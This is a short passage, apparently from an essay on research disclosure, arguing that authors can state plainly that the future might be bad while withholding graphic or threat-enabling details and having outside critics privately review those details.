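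These drawbacks depend on what authors hold back. Readers can assess the argument almost as well without a graphic description or a method for making threats more effective. But if authors avoid saying that the future might be bad, they leave out one of the main points in dispute. They can make that claim in plain language, explain why it doesn't justify violence and describe what could reduce the danger. When a paper contains details that could help someone make threats, its authors could keep those details private and ask critics outside their organisation to check them.
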